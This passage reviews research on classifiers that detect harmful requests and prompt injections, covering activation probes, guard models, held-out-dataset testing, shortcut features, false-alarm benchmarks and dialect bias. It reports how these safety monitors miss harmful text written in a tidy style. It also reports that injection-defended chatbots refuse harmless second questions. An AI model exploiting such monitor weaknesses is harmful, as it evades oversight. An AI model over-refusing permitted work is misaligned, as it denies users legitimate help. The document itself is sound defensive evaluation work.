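The quality of the rewrites also matters. "How to make a bread" is unidiomatic, and swapping single words in a long request about hacking or fraud may leave some of the harmful meaning in place. A probe that flagged such a prompt would be partly right. Asking the language models directly about the rewrites would have been a good check, but they were asked only about the original datasets. Still, it's unlikely that most of the rewrites stayed harmful, since up to 100% of their paraphrases passed.

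### What the training data left open

Wang and colleagues' training sets contained no harmless requests in the harmful style, so nothing in the data favoured a rule based on harm over one based on style. The probes' failure on the rewrites shows that they learned the rule based on style, but not that the activations lacked information about harm. The experiments therefore don't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that reliance on surface patterns is inherent to probing.

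Experiments that intervene on a model's activations suggest that the model represents harmfulness itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction in activation space for harmfulness that differs from the direction for refusal. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm, while pushing them along the harmfulness direction could lead the model to treat harmless instructions as harmful. That second effect would be odd if probes for harmfulness detected only writing style.

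The other kind of experiment trains probes on better data. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that contain the same alarming words. In each round, Tsatsos held out one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing those words. Across four language models, the probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728 and prompt length alone reached 0.508. The activations therefore contained useful information that simple text features did not.

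That advantage shrank on prompts from another source. When the same probes were used to separate toxic OR-Bench prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous, their AUCs were between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lead was only 0.03. Tsatsos regards this as a partial reproduction of Wang and colleagues' negative result, which seems right. Matched prompts improved the probes, but the probes were still partly detecting whether a prompt looked harmful.

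High scores on an ordinary benchmark don't help determine whether a probe responds to content or wording. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes on Llama-3.1-8B with F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on Aegis 2.0. It concludes that the activations contain safety information that a simple classifier can separate. That may well be true, but Wang and colleagues' probes also scored about 99% before the prompts were rewritten.

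### When the threshold fails and the ranking survives

The accuracies in *False Sense of Security* depend on a fixed threshold, so a low accuracy could result from a badly placed threshold or a real loss of information.

The Gemma-3-27B probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. The flagged Dolly prompts must have scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so the AUC for these two datasets is at most 0.898, but it could be as low as 0. If it is near 0.898, a developer could fix most of the errors by moving the threshold, as Sadhu and colleagues did for Qwen3Guard with ten labelled pairs. If it is near 0, the probe is worse than chance at telling the two datasets apart.

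The same doubt applies to the rewrites, because a rewrite that stays above the threshold may still have scored far below the original. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations, and the harmless rewrites clustered with the harmful prompts they came from. However, they used principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. Harm could lie along a direction with less variation, which the plot would not show but a well-trained probe could still use.

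Tsatsos set the probes' threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. At that threshold, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores overall. The probes still ranked prompts better than chance, with AUCs well above 0.5. At their default threshold, they caught 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless ones that sound dangerous. They flagged only 0 to 3% of 500 Alpaca instructions, so a test with Alpaca as its only benign source would have missed the high false-positive rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

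In *The Illusion of Intent*, a study of probes for malicious requests, the AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words. Changing the threshold could not have fixed this. If the removal had only left the probes without evidence, the AUC would have dropped to about 0.5. Below 0.10, a random benign prompt outscores a random harmful one more than nine times in ten. The probes must still have been responding to some difference between the classes, but they now ranked the classes in the wrong order. The drop is strong evidence that the probes depended on vocabulary, but it also means that the ablation did more than delete information.

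More varied training data seems to help with ranking. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B probe on many sources, leaving out each benchmark they tested it on. The probe reached an AUC of 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.81 on HarmBench, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 78% of AdvBench prompts and 24% of HarmBench prompts.

David and Fomin also tried to use the models' ability to classify inputs when asked directly. They appended a short instruction to classify the input and trained the probe on the activations at the end of the instruction. On HarmBench, the AUC for Llama rose from 0.81 to 0.91 when they named the classes "malicious" and "benign", and to 0.90 when they named them "A" and "B". At a 1% false-positive rate, however, "malicious" and "benign" raised recall from 24% to 45%, while "A" and "B" lowered it to under 5%.

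David and Fomin present the A/B version as an answer to Wang and colleagues' point about trigger words, since the improvement doesn't depend on any attack vocabulary in the instruction. That rules out one trivial explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't answer the original objection, which is about trigger words in the user's prompt, and those were still there. They don't claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness. To test that, they would need to run it on harmless rewrites like the ones GPT-4o made from AdvBench.

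## Testing on data sources left out of training

Testing a classifier on a held-out source checks for reliance on anything peculiar to a dataset, including cues nobody has thought of, whereas rewriting prompts tests for a cue someone already suspects, such as phrasing. Fomin left out each dataset in turn and calls the method leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. The idea comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies how models perform on data from new settings.

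### The procedure

1. Merge datasets that are near-copies in design. Fomin merged two that both ask a model to reveal a password and use the same system prompt.
2. Remove texts that occur in more than one dataset.
3. Leave out one dataset and train a classifier on all the others. Every other step that learns from data, such as selecting features or setting the threshold, must also do without the left-out dataset.
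4. Score each text in the left-out dataset and save the scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining dataset, starting with a new classifier each time.
6. Report the result for each dataset, and compare it with a same-source test of the same kind of classifier.

With K datasets, a developer has to train K classifiers. Each takes minutes to train if it is a logistic regression on saved activations, but training a large guard model K times could take too much compute.

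Step 3 is easy to violate. Fomin chose which layer to probe by its held-out accuracy for three of the study's four language models, so those held-out scores are probably a little too high.

### Datasets with only one class

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so leaving it out gives a recall but no false-positive rate, while leaving out Dolly gives only a false-positive rate. Neither dataset alone gives an AUC, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds.

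Pooling the scores is flawed because they come from different classifiers. Suppose there are four datasets of equal size, two harmful and two benign, and a useless classifier that scores every text as the share of harmful examples in its training data. That share is 1/3 when a harmful dataset is left out and 2/3 when a benign one is. Every harmful text therefore scores below every benign one, and the pooled AUC is 0 instead of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

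Real classifiers have a milder version of this problem. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) trained logistic regressions on random data, leaving out one example at a time, and got an average pooled AUC of 0.23. They correct for this by keeping the class balance the same in every round. In Fomin's collection, leaving out a large malicious dataset lowers the malicious share of the training data from 47% to about 41%, while leaving out Dolly raises it to about 52%. Fomin's logistic regression gave the two classes equal total weight, which should remove most of the bias.

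A cleaner alternative would be to leave out one harmful and one benign dataset at a time. This would adapt the method in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), which leaves out one positive and one negative example together so that a single classifier scores both. Fomin's six malicious and five benign datasets would make 30 pairs, each with its own AUC.

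Some tests draw only one class from sources left out of training. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on harmful prompts from an Anthropic red-team collection and benign ones from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing chatbots. The harmful test prompts came from three new sources, but the benign ones again came from AlpacaEval. The best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.990. A classifier that had learned only to recognise AlpacaEval, and flagged everything else, could have done just as well. Nearly a third of the harmful test prompts came from a Bengali collection, so language alone would also have distinguished many of them from the benign prompts.

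The test set in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) includes five sources of harmful prompts that were not used in training, but 97% of its 3,296 prompts are harmful. A classifier that flagged every prompt would be 97% accurate, and the hundred or so benign prompts are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

### Precedents in hate-speech detection

Hate speech researchers ran into this problem years earlier, with datasets that contain both classes. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same simple text classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The classifier trained on a popular set of tweets collected by Waseem and Hovy had an F1 of 80.5 out of 100 on tweets from that set, but only 53.0 to 61.7 on the other datasets.

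Waseem and Hovy collected tweets by searching for terms likely to turn up abuse, and many of the results were sexist remarks about female football commentators. Words such as "football" and "sport" therefore appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues ran a classifier trained on this data on 500 new tweets containing those two words. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. The training data had hardly any harmless tweets about football, just as a moderation log paired with Alpaca has no harmless forum posts.

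Two datasets with broader sampling did much better, even though one contained Wikipedia comments and the other tweets. Training on one and testing on the other lowered scores by only 1.5 to 3.5 points compared with a same-source test.

Wiegand and colleagues attributed most of the problem to sampling, but their datasets also came from different text sources. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied both kinds of sampling to the same large datasets. Topic-based sampling lowered the F1 score, averaged over the two classes, by about 7 points on one dataset and 3 on the other, while the original comparison had differences of up to 18. These numbers fit their conclusion that the source of the text matters more than the sampling, though sampling clearly still matters.

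Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) re-examined two published detectors with F1 scores above 90 on the Waseem and Hovy tweets in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. In both evaluations, test data had leaked into training. One detector's word features had been learned from the whole dataset. For the other, the hateful tweets had been copied three times before the data was split, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. With these errors corrected, F1 fell to 73 and 80. On a separate dataset of tweets about women and immigrants, both detectors scored 47 and caught only about 13% of the hateful tweets.

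Part of the explanation was that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues calculate that a rule that only recognised those two users would score 87. When they split the data so that no user appeared in both training and testing, the detectors scored 44 and 35. A classifier can thus learn to recognise individual authors within a dataset, and leaving whole datasets out of training would not show whether it had learned to recognise the authors or the dataset.

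They then limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. On the unfamiliar test set, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 for one detector and 62 for the other, with half as many training examples. But F1 for harmless tweets fell from about 73 to 50 and 46, so the average over the two classes improved by only 4 to 7 points. The added dataset supplied only hateful tweets, which is the same flaw as adding instruction data that supplies only benign examples. The detectors may partly have learned to flag more tweets, whether hateful or not.

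Performance losses vary widely between studies. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) cites one comparison of four datasets in which F1 fell by 2 to 30 points.

### Fomin's results

Besides plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, the attacks in Fomin's collection include instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools, and attempts to extract a password. Fomin compared the two kinds of test on Llama-3.1-8B and three other language models:

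| Language model | Same-source AUC | Held-out-source AUC | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points.) All four probes looked almost perfect in the same-source test, so one could not tell from that test that the two Qwen probes would do nearly twice as badly as the others on new sources.

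Results for single datasets varied much more. These are for the Llama probe at a threshold of 0.5:

| Left-out dataset | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool output | 100% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 100% | 79.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 100% | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | 55.8% |
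| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 100% | 42.8% |
| Dolly | Instructions | 0% | 99.6% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 0% | 98.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompts | 0% | 95.1% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 0% | 92.4% |
| Enron | Office emails | 0% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 30% | 96.7% |
| WildJailbreak | Mixed | 91% | 78.6% |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 40% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Mixed | 37% | 77.7% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 50% | 69.1% |
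| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% |

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each with and without its own examples in the training data. On Enron, accuracy was 99.2% when other Enron emails were in the training data and 82.6% when none were. The drop was 25.4 points on Jayavibhav but only 1.2 on SafeGuard. These comparisons are inexact because the two figures for each dataset come from different samples.

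A result for one language model doesn't carry over to another. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Results also depend on where in the prompt the activations are read. Reading them at the end, after the markers that open the assistant's turn, raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, and a developer facing an unfamiliar source would not know which threshold to use.

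### Why instruction data flatters the average

The Llama probe classified 81.8% of all the texts correctly. Without Dolly and OpenOrca, which supply 19% of the texts, its accuracy drops to 77.9%. These two datasets have a larger effect on the false-positive rate, which is 1.2% on the two combined and 6.8% on all five benign datasets. They also inflate the pooled AUC, since they supply more than a third of its benign texts.

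Dolly is easy when left out partly because OpenOrca and the two other prompt collections, which also consist largely of ordinary requests to an assistant, stay in training. Some of Dolly's own texts may remain too. Fomin found that 10.5% of texts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them among the wholly benign datasets, and expects that removing these duplicates would widen the gap.

Having similar datasets in training helped only modestly. When Fomin left out all five benign datasets together, accuracy on them fell from 94.2% to 90.5%. The mixed datasets still supplied about 15,000 benign texts, which seem to have been enough for the probe to recognise most ordinary requests.

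Enron differs because, when it is left out, the remaining training emails come from LLMail, where every email carries an attack, and from BIPIA, where most texts do. The probe could therefore have learned to associate emails with attacks. Fomin didn't test this, but a developer could by adding a few hundred harmless emails from another source to the training data and checking whether the false alarms on Enron disappear.

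Leaving out one dataset at a time also can't expose a shortcut that works on all of them. If every benign dataset consisted of cleanly written requests to an assistant, a classifier that labeled such requests benign would do well in every round. It would fail only on text like the Enron emails, which aren't requests to an assistant, so a useful test of the benign class needs at least one such source.

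### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a model that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as role-play or garbled characters. The classifier that identified a text's dataset with 96.6% accuracy used these features. Accuracy was 89.1% with raw activations from the main probe's layer.

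To find out which features matter to a safety classifier only because of one dataset, Fomin devised a retention score. It compares a feature's weight in a classifier trained on everything with its weight when each dataset is left out:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. The score is the lowest of these ratios. In a made-up example with three datasets:

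| | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Feature 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Feature 1 keeps at least 85% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Almost all of Feature 2's weight depends on dataset C, although it looks just as important as Feature 1 in the full classifier. If the weight changes sign, the ratio is negative.

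Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) met this criterion on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the threshold, since on Llama a threshold of 0.3 flags 14% and one of 0.7 flags 56%. Six of the 14 Llama features were clearly more common in malicious texts than in benign ones, so simply comparing how often each feature occurs in the two classes would not have flagged them.

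"Shortcut" may be too strong a word for some of these features. If feature 2 responds to requests for a password, and C is the only dataset with such requests, its weight will fall sharply without C even though it is good evidence of an attack. The score can also miss shortcuts. A feature that responds to tidy assistant-style prompts could keep its weight in every round because several benign datasets contain them.

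### Seven corrections that failed

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on its data sources. The changes in held-out performance below are in percentage points. The last method used Gemma, and the others used Llama.

| Correction | Change |
|---|---|
| Remove the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight texts so that every dataset counts equally | −1.0 |
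| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| A weaker version of equal weighting for datasets | −0.5 |
| Balance the harmful and benign classes | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Train the features so that a second classifier cannot tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Set the 22 flagged features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these methods came close to closing the gap. Reweighting was unlikely to help where a source has only one class, because it can't add harmful requests in the style of Dolly.

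Removing the directions that identify a dataset lowered accuracy the most. Deleting 16 random directions hardly changed it (−0.02 points), so the loss came from deleting these particular ones. They also held 9.2% of the safety probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks, as DeGrave and colleagues warned with X-rays. Results varied widely around the average, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

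Fomin tuned these methods only to a reasonable extent, and says that better settings may exist for the one that trains against a second classifier. The results are good evidence that no ready-made fix works on this collection, but they don't prove that none could work.

### Other explanations for the gap

Removing all 14 flagged features on Llama changed AUC by only 0.1 point, so they may not cause the loss on new datasets. Performance rose slightly on Deepset and fell slightly on Jayavibhav. Other features probably carry the same information, though the flagged features may never have mattered much.

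One-class datasets don't explain the whole loss, since the average loss on five mixed datasets was 12.5 points. Surface differences between the classes could be responsible, as could disagreement about what counts as malicious. Deepset's attacks, for example, include attempts to draw out political bias, which another dataset's developers might well have labelled benign.

A dataset left out of training can also test a different task from the one a detector was built for. According to *GuardNet* (2026), Protect AI's detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts it had not seen. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, but the zero mostly reflects the difference in task, because the JBB-Behaviors prompts directly request harmful things and the detector was built to find prompt injections. In Fomin's test, it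 also missed every plain harmful request but caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks and all the attempts to extract a password.

Such results are easier to interpret when there are several held-out tests that differ in known ways. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three: a broad range of jailbreaks, a mix of injections and harmless prompts that resemble them, and a set of injections without deliberate look-alikes. A detector that fails only on the look-alikes has a problem with false alarms, while one that fails only on jailbreaks may have learned a narrower task.

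### Why Fomin's probes lost less than Wang's

Wang and colleagues saw probes miss most unfamiliar harmful requests, while Fomin's Llama probe kept an AUC of 0.912. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on three of the same datasets:

| Training data | Dolly passed | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
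| All other datasets in the collection (Fomin) | 99.6% | 42.8% | 90.8% |

The studies' results differ much less on HarmBench than in their headline numbers. Fomin's probe, too, missed more than half of the HarmBench texts. A pooled AUC doesn't show this failure because HarmBench makes up only 400 of the 105,000 texts, and because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

The large difference is on AdvBench, and it depends on HarmBench being in the training data. When Fomin left out both of these collections of plain harmful requests, recall on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, close to the recall of Wang and colleagues' better probe. The many jailbreaks and injections still in the training data did not make up for the missing requests. Fomin's probes seem to have done better largely because the training data usually still included a dataset similar to the one left out.

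Training on a variety of sources probably helps even without adding more data. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, found that combining hate-speech datasets made models more robust even when the total amount of data was held constant. Fomin didn't vary the number of sources, so that study can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having tens of thousands more examples.

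It also matters whether each source contains both classes. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained three versions of a guard model, each on a single dataset with harmful and harmless prompts. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
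|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Within each column, the test set stays the same and only the training data changes. Training on another dataset lowers the score by 5.7 to 15.1 points, which is similar to Fomin's average on mixed datasets. So training on a single dataset doesn't always make performance collapse on others. A fine-tuned guard model differs from a probe in many ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the poor performance Wang and colleagues found came from drawing each class from a different source.

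A developer who has only a moderation log and Alpaca is in the same position as Wang and colleagues, and can't run a leave-one-dataset-out test because removing either source would leave only one class in the training set. The developer would need outside test data, including both harmless forum posts and new violations.

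## False alarms and missed harm in use

A classifier that has learned to recognise the sources of its training data flags harmless text that resembles the violations and passes harmful text that resembles the benign examples.

If a classifier were trained with a moderation log as its harmful class and Alpaca as its benign class, it would probably flag a friendly reply on a gaming forum, such as "omg ur killing me, worst pun ever, i hate u lol". It would probably miss a threat written with the correct punctuation and even tone of instruction data, such as "Dear neighbour, People like you do not belong in this building. Kindly leave before something unfortunate happens."

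### Benchmarks for over-flagging

Three benchmarks collect harmless prompts that look harmful. The first, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, including figures of speech, definitions, safe targets ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") and safe settings ("How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?"). It also includes 200 unsafe versions of these questions, made with small edits, to detect models that accept everything.

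OR-Bench is far larger, with about 80,000 prompts. According to *When Safety Blocks Sense* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025), its makers rewrote harmful prompts until language models acting as moderators judged them harmless. *InjecGuard* introduces NotInject, a test set for prompt-injection detectors. Its developers looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, then had language models write harmless sentences containing them. The set has 113 sentences with one such trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.

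Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, ran five recent guard models on the first two benchmarks:

| Guard model | Safe XSTest prompts flagged | Safe OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| WildGuard-7B | 1.1% | 8.6% |

The guards' ranking nearly reverses between the two columns, so neither figure is a reliable measure of a guard's general tendency to over-flag. WildGuard's low rate on XSTest may be partly due to its training data, where safe prompts tend to be questions, as they do in XSTest. Lek and colleagues found that WildGuard flagged 23% of PHTest, another collection of harmless prompts with alarming wording.

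Results also vary within OR-Bench. *DDOR* (2026) reports that the smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen model flagged 75.5% of the safe prompts in a sample of 300, half from OR-Bench's hard subset and half from its toxic subset. This test used a smaller model and harder prompts than those in the table, but its labels also differ because people assigned them. The published error rates are consistent with 102 safe prompts and 198 harmful ones. If those counts are right, the annotators judged at least 48 of the 150 prompts from the hard subset harmful, although OR-Bench presents that subset as safe.

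On NotInject, Lek and colleagues found few false alarms from general guard models. Granite Guardian had the most, flagging 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard's count rose from none to four. LLaDA-Guard, their own model, flagged none, but zero flags in 113 sentences is still compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 2.6%. These guards are meant to detect harmful requests, so the vocabulary of injection attacks may have little effect on their results.

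All three benchmarks test for alarming words in otherwise ordinary prompts or sentences. None of them contains forum posts, so a guard could do well on all three and still flag the reply about the pun.

### Position, trigger words and topic

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar shortcuts, mainly in chatbots fine-tuned to reject injected instructions rather than in stand-alone classifiers. In the training data for these defences, the attacks also share surface features that few of the harmless examples have.

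Position is one such feature, because injected instructions tend to come late in a prompt. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions from the MMLU benchmark into one prompt and counted how often the chatbot refused each. StruQ and SecAlign are the two fine-tuning methods.

| Chatbot | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
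| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

This effect is very large, and people do ask two things at once. But an added question has the same structure as an injected instruction, so some of these refusals may be close to what the defence was trained to do.

The evidence on trigger words is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives an increase in refusals of up to 50%, but for the fine-tuned chatbots the change on prompts with trigger words ranged from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 12, compared with the same chatbot without a defence. The high figure comes from Lakera Guard, one of five stand-alone detectors that Li and colleagues also tested. It flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with three trigger words,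 but the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways.

Deleting the trigger words from the same prompts is a fairer test:

| Detector | With trigger words | Trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words account for more than half of Protect AI's false alarms here and most of Prompt Guard 2's. Deepset's detector flags nearly everything, whether or not it contains trigger words.

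To test the effect of topic, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, which are far from the defences' training data. Average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. However, five of the six averages they report match those from the two-question test, so the drop seems to be mostly the same position effect counted again. On first questions alone, StruQ lowered Llama 3's MMLU accuracy only from 68% to 60%. Mistral's fell further, from 45.5% to 29.9%, but fine-tuning can damage a model's general ability without making it sensitive to topic.

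### Dialect

If a classifier learns to associate a dialect with harm, its false alarms fall on the people who speak that dialect. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. The labels were part of the problem. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

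In 2021, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tried several standard methods for removing this kind of bias, with limited success. They concluded that correcting the labels works better than repairing a model trained on bad ones.

Instruction data can produce the same error even when every label is right. Alpaca's machine-written instructions are in standard English, so if they make up the whole benign class, African American English appears only among the violations. Relabelling can't fix that, because the training set has no harmless posts in the dialect to relabel.

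Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) warn in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* that their probe could raise more false alarms for groups whose style happens to correlate with the harmful label in the training data. They recommend testing each group separately.

### Harm in tidy prose

Missed harm is harder to study in use than false alarms. People complain when a platform removes a harmless post, but a threat that stays up is discovered only if someone reports it.

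The best evidence on style comes from tests of safety judges, models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras and colleagues (2025) tested four judges, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, on answers presented in different styles and found that changing the style alone shifted their error rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites this result among findings that small changes in style can substantially increase the share of harmful answers that judges miss.

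Testing judges after they are trained can't show why they are sensitive to style. Their harmless training examples may have had a distinctive style, or their harmful ones may have come in too few styles. The harmful inputs that Wang and colleagues' probes missed are more direct evidence about the benign class, because the source of the probes' benign examples was known.

### Why a low rate on Alpaca says little about traffic

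The false-positive rate in use is a weighted average over the registers in which people write:

FPR = Σᵣ πᵣ · fᵣ

Here πᵣ is the share of harmless traffic in register r, and fᵣ is the false-positive rate on that register. Suppose a classifier flags 12% of harmless slangy posts and 0.4% of harmless tidy requests, which is the only one of the two rates that a test on Alpaca measures. The overall false-positive rate is about 1.6% if 90% of harmless traffic is tidy and the rest slangy, but 10.8% if those shares are reversed.

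Developers still report such tests as evidence of low false-alarm rates. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that their probe, HERALD, raises false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts across seven benchmarks, including MMLU, Alpaca and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems). It raised none on GSM8K with any of four language models. But a classifier that had learned only to recognise the sources of prompts would also let maths problems through.

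The average also obscures HERALD's false-alarm rate on Alpaca, which was between 2.9% and 6.1% depending on the language model. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, HERALD's F1 was between 63 and 75 out of 100, compared with 97 to 99 on HarmBench. F1 doesn't separate false alarms from missed harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that their training data may have had too little of the stylistic variety found in ToxicChat.

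Lin and colleagues come closer to measuring real traffic, because they ran the same guards on Alpaca and on WildChat's recorded conversations:

| Guard model | Alpaca requests flagged | WildChat requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.2% | 10.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.6% | 5.5% |

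They describe both datasets as benign traffic, which is a mistake for WildChat unless someone has screened it. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 6% of WildChat's user messages, so many of these flags are probably correct, but nobody can say how many without human review.

The choice of traffic also affects estimates of how many checks a first-stage classifier can avoid. In one proposed set-up, *PGuard* screens every answer and sends only the flagged ones to a slower guard model. It flagged 0.215% of Alpaca answers, which Lin and colleagues present as a 99.8% reduction in second-stage checks. Other versions of PGuard flagged about 5% of WildChat answers. At that rate, the slower model would check more than twenty times as many answers, though the reduction would still be about 95%.

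### Measuring errors on real traffic

An operator can have people review a random sample of flagged texts and a random sample of unflagged ones. Reviewing only the flagged texts gives precision but not recall. If F is the number of flagged texts and U the number of unflagged ones, and reviewers find that a share p of the flagged sample and a share q of the unflagged sample is harmful, then

recall ≈ F·p / (F·p + U·q)

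and

false-positive rate ≈ F·(1 − p) / (F·(1 − p) + U·(1 − q))

Say a forum has 100,000 posts and the classifier flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers check a sample from each group and find that 60% of the flagged posts are harmful, compared with 6 of 2,000 unflagged posts, or 0.3%. These rates imply that the classifier caught 1,200 harmful posts and missed 294, so its recall is about 80%. Its false-positive rate is about 0.8%.

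The recall estimate is based on only six posts, so sampling error alone makes anything from about 65% to 92% plausible. Operators can get a more precise estimate by reviewing more posts that scored just below the threshold and giving each a lower weight in the calculation. They also need to review some posts that scored very low, because a classifier that treats tidy prose as a sign of harmlessness may give a neatly written threat a score near zero.

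Reviewers should also record each text's register and length, so that the operator can calculate both error rates for each combination. In the earlier example, an overall rate of 1.6% would hide the 12% rate on slangy posts. Length needs its own breakdown because Lek and colleagues found that several guards got worse when the decisive phrase came early in a long prompt. Small groups need extra sampling, since a false-positive rate of 1% produces only about ten errors among 1,000 harmless posts.

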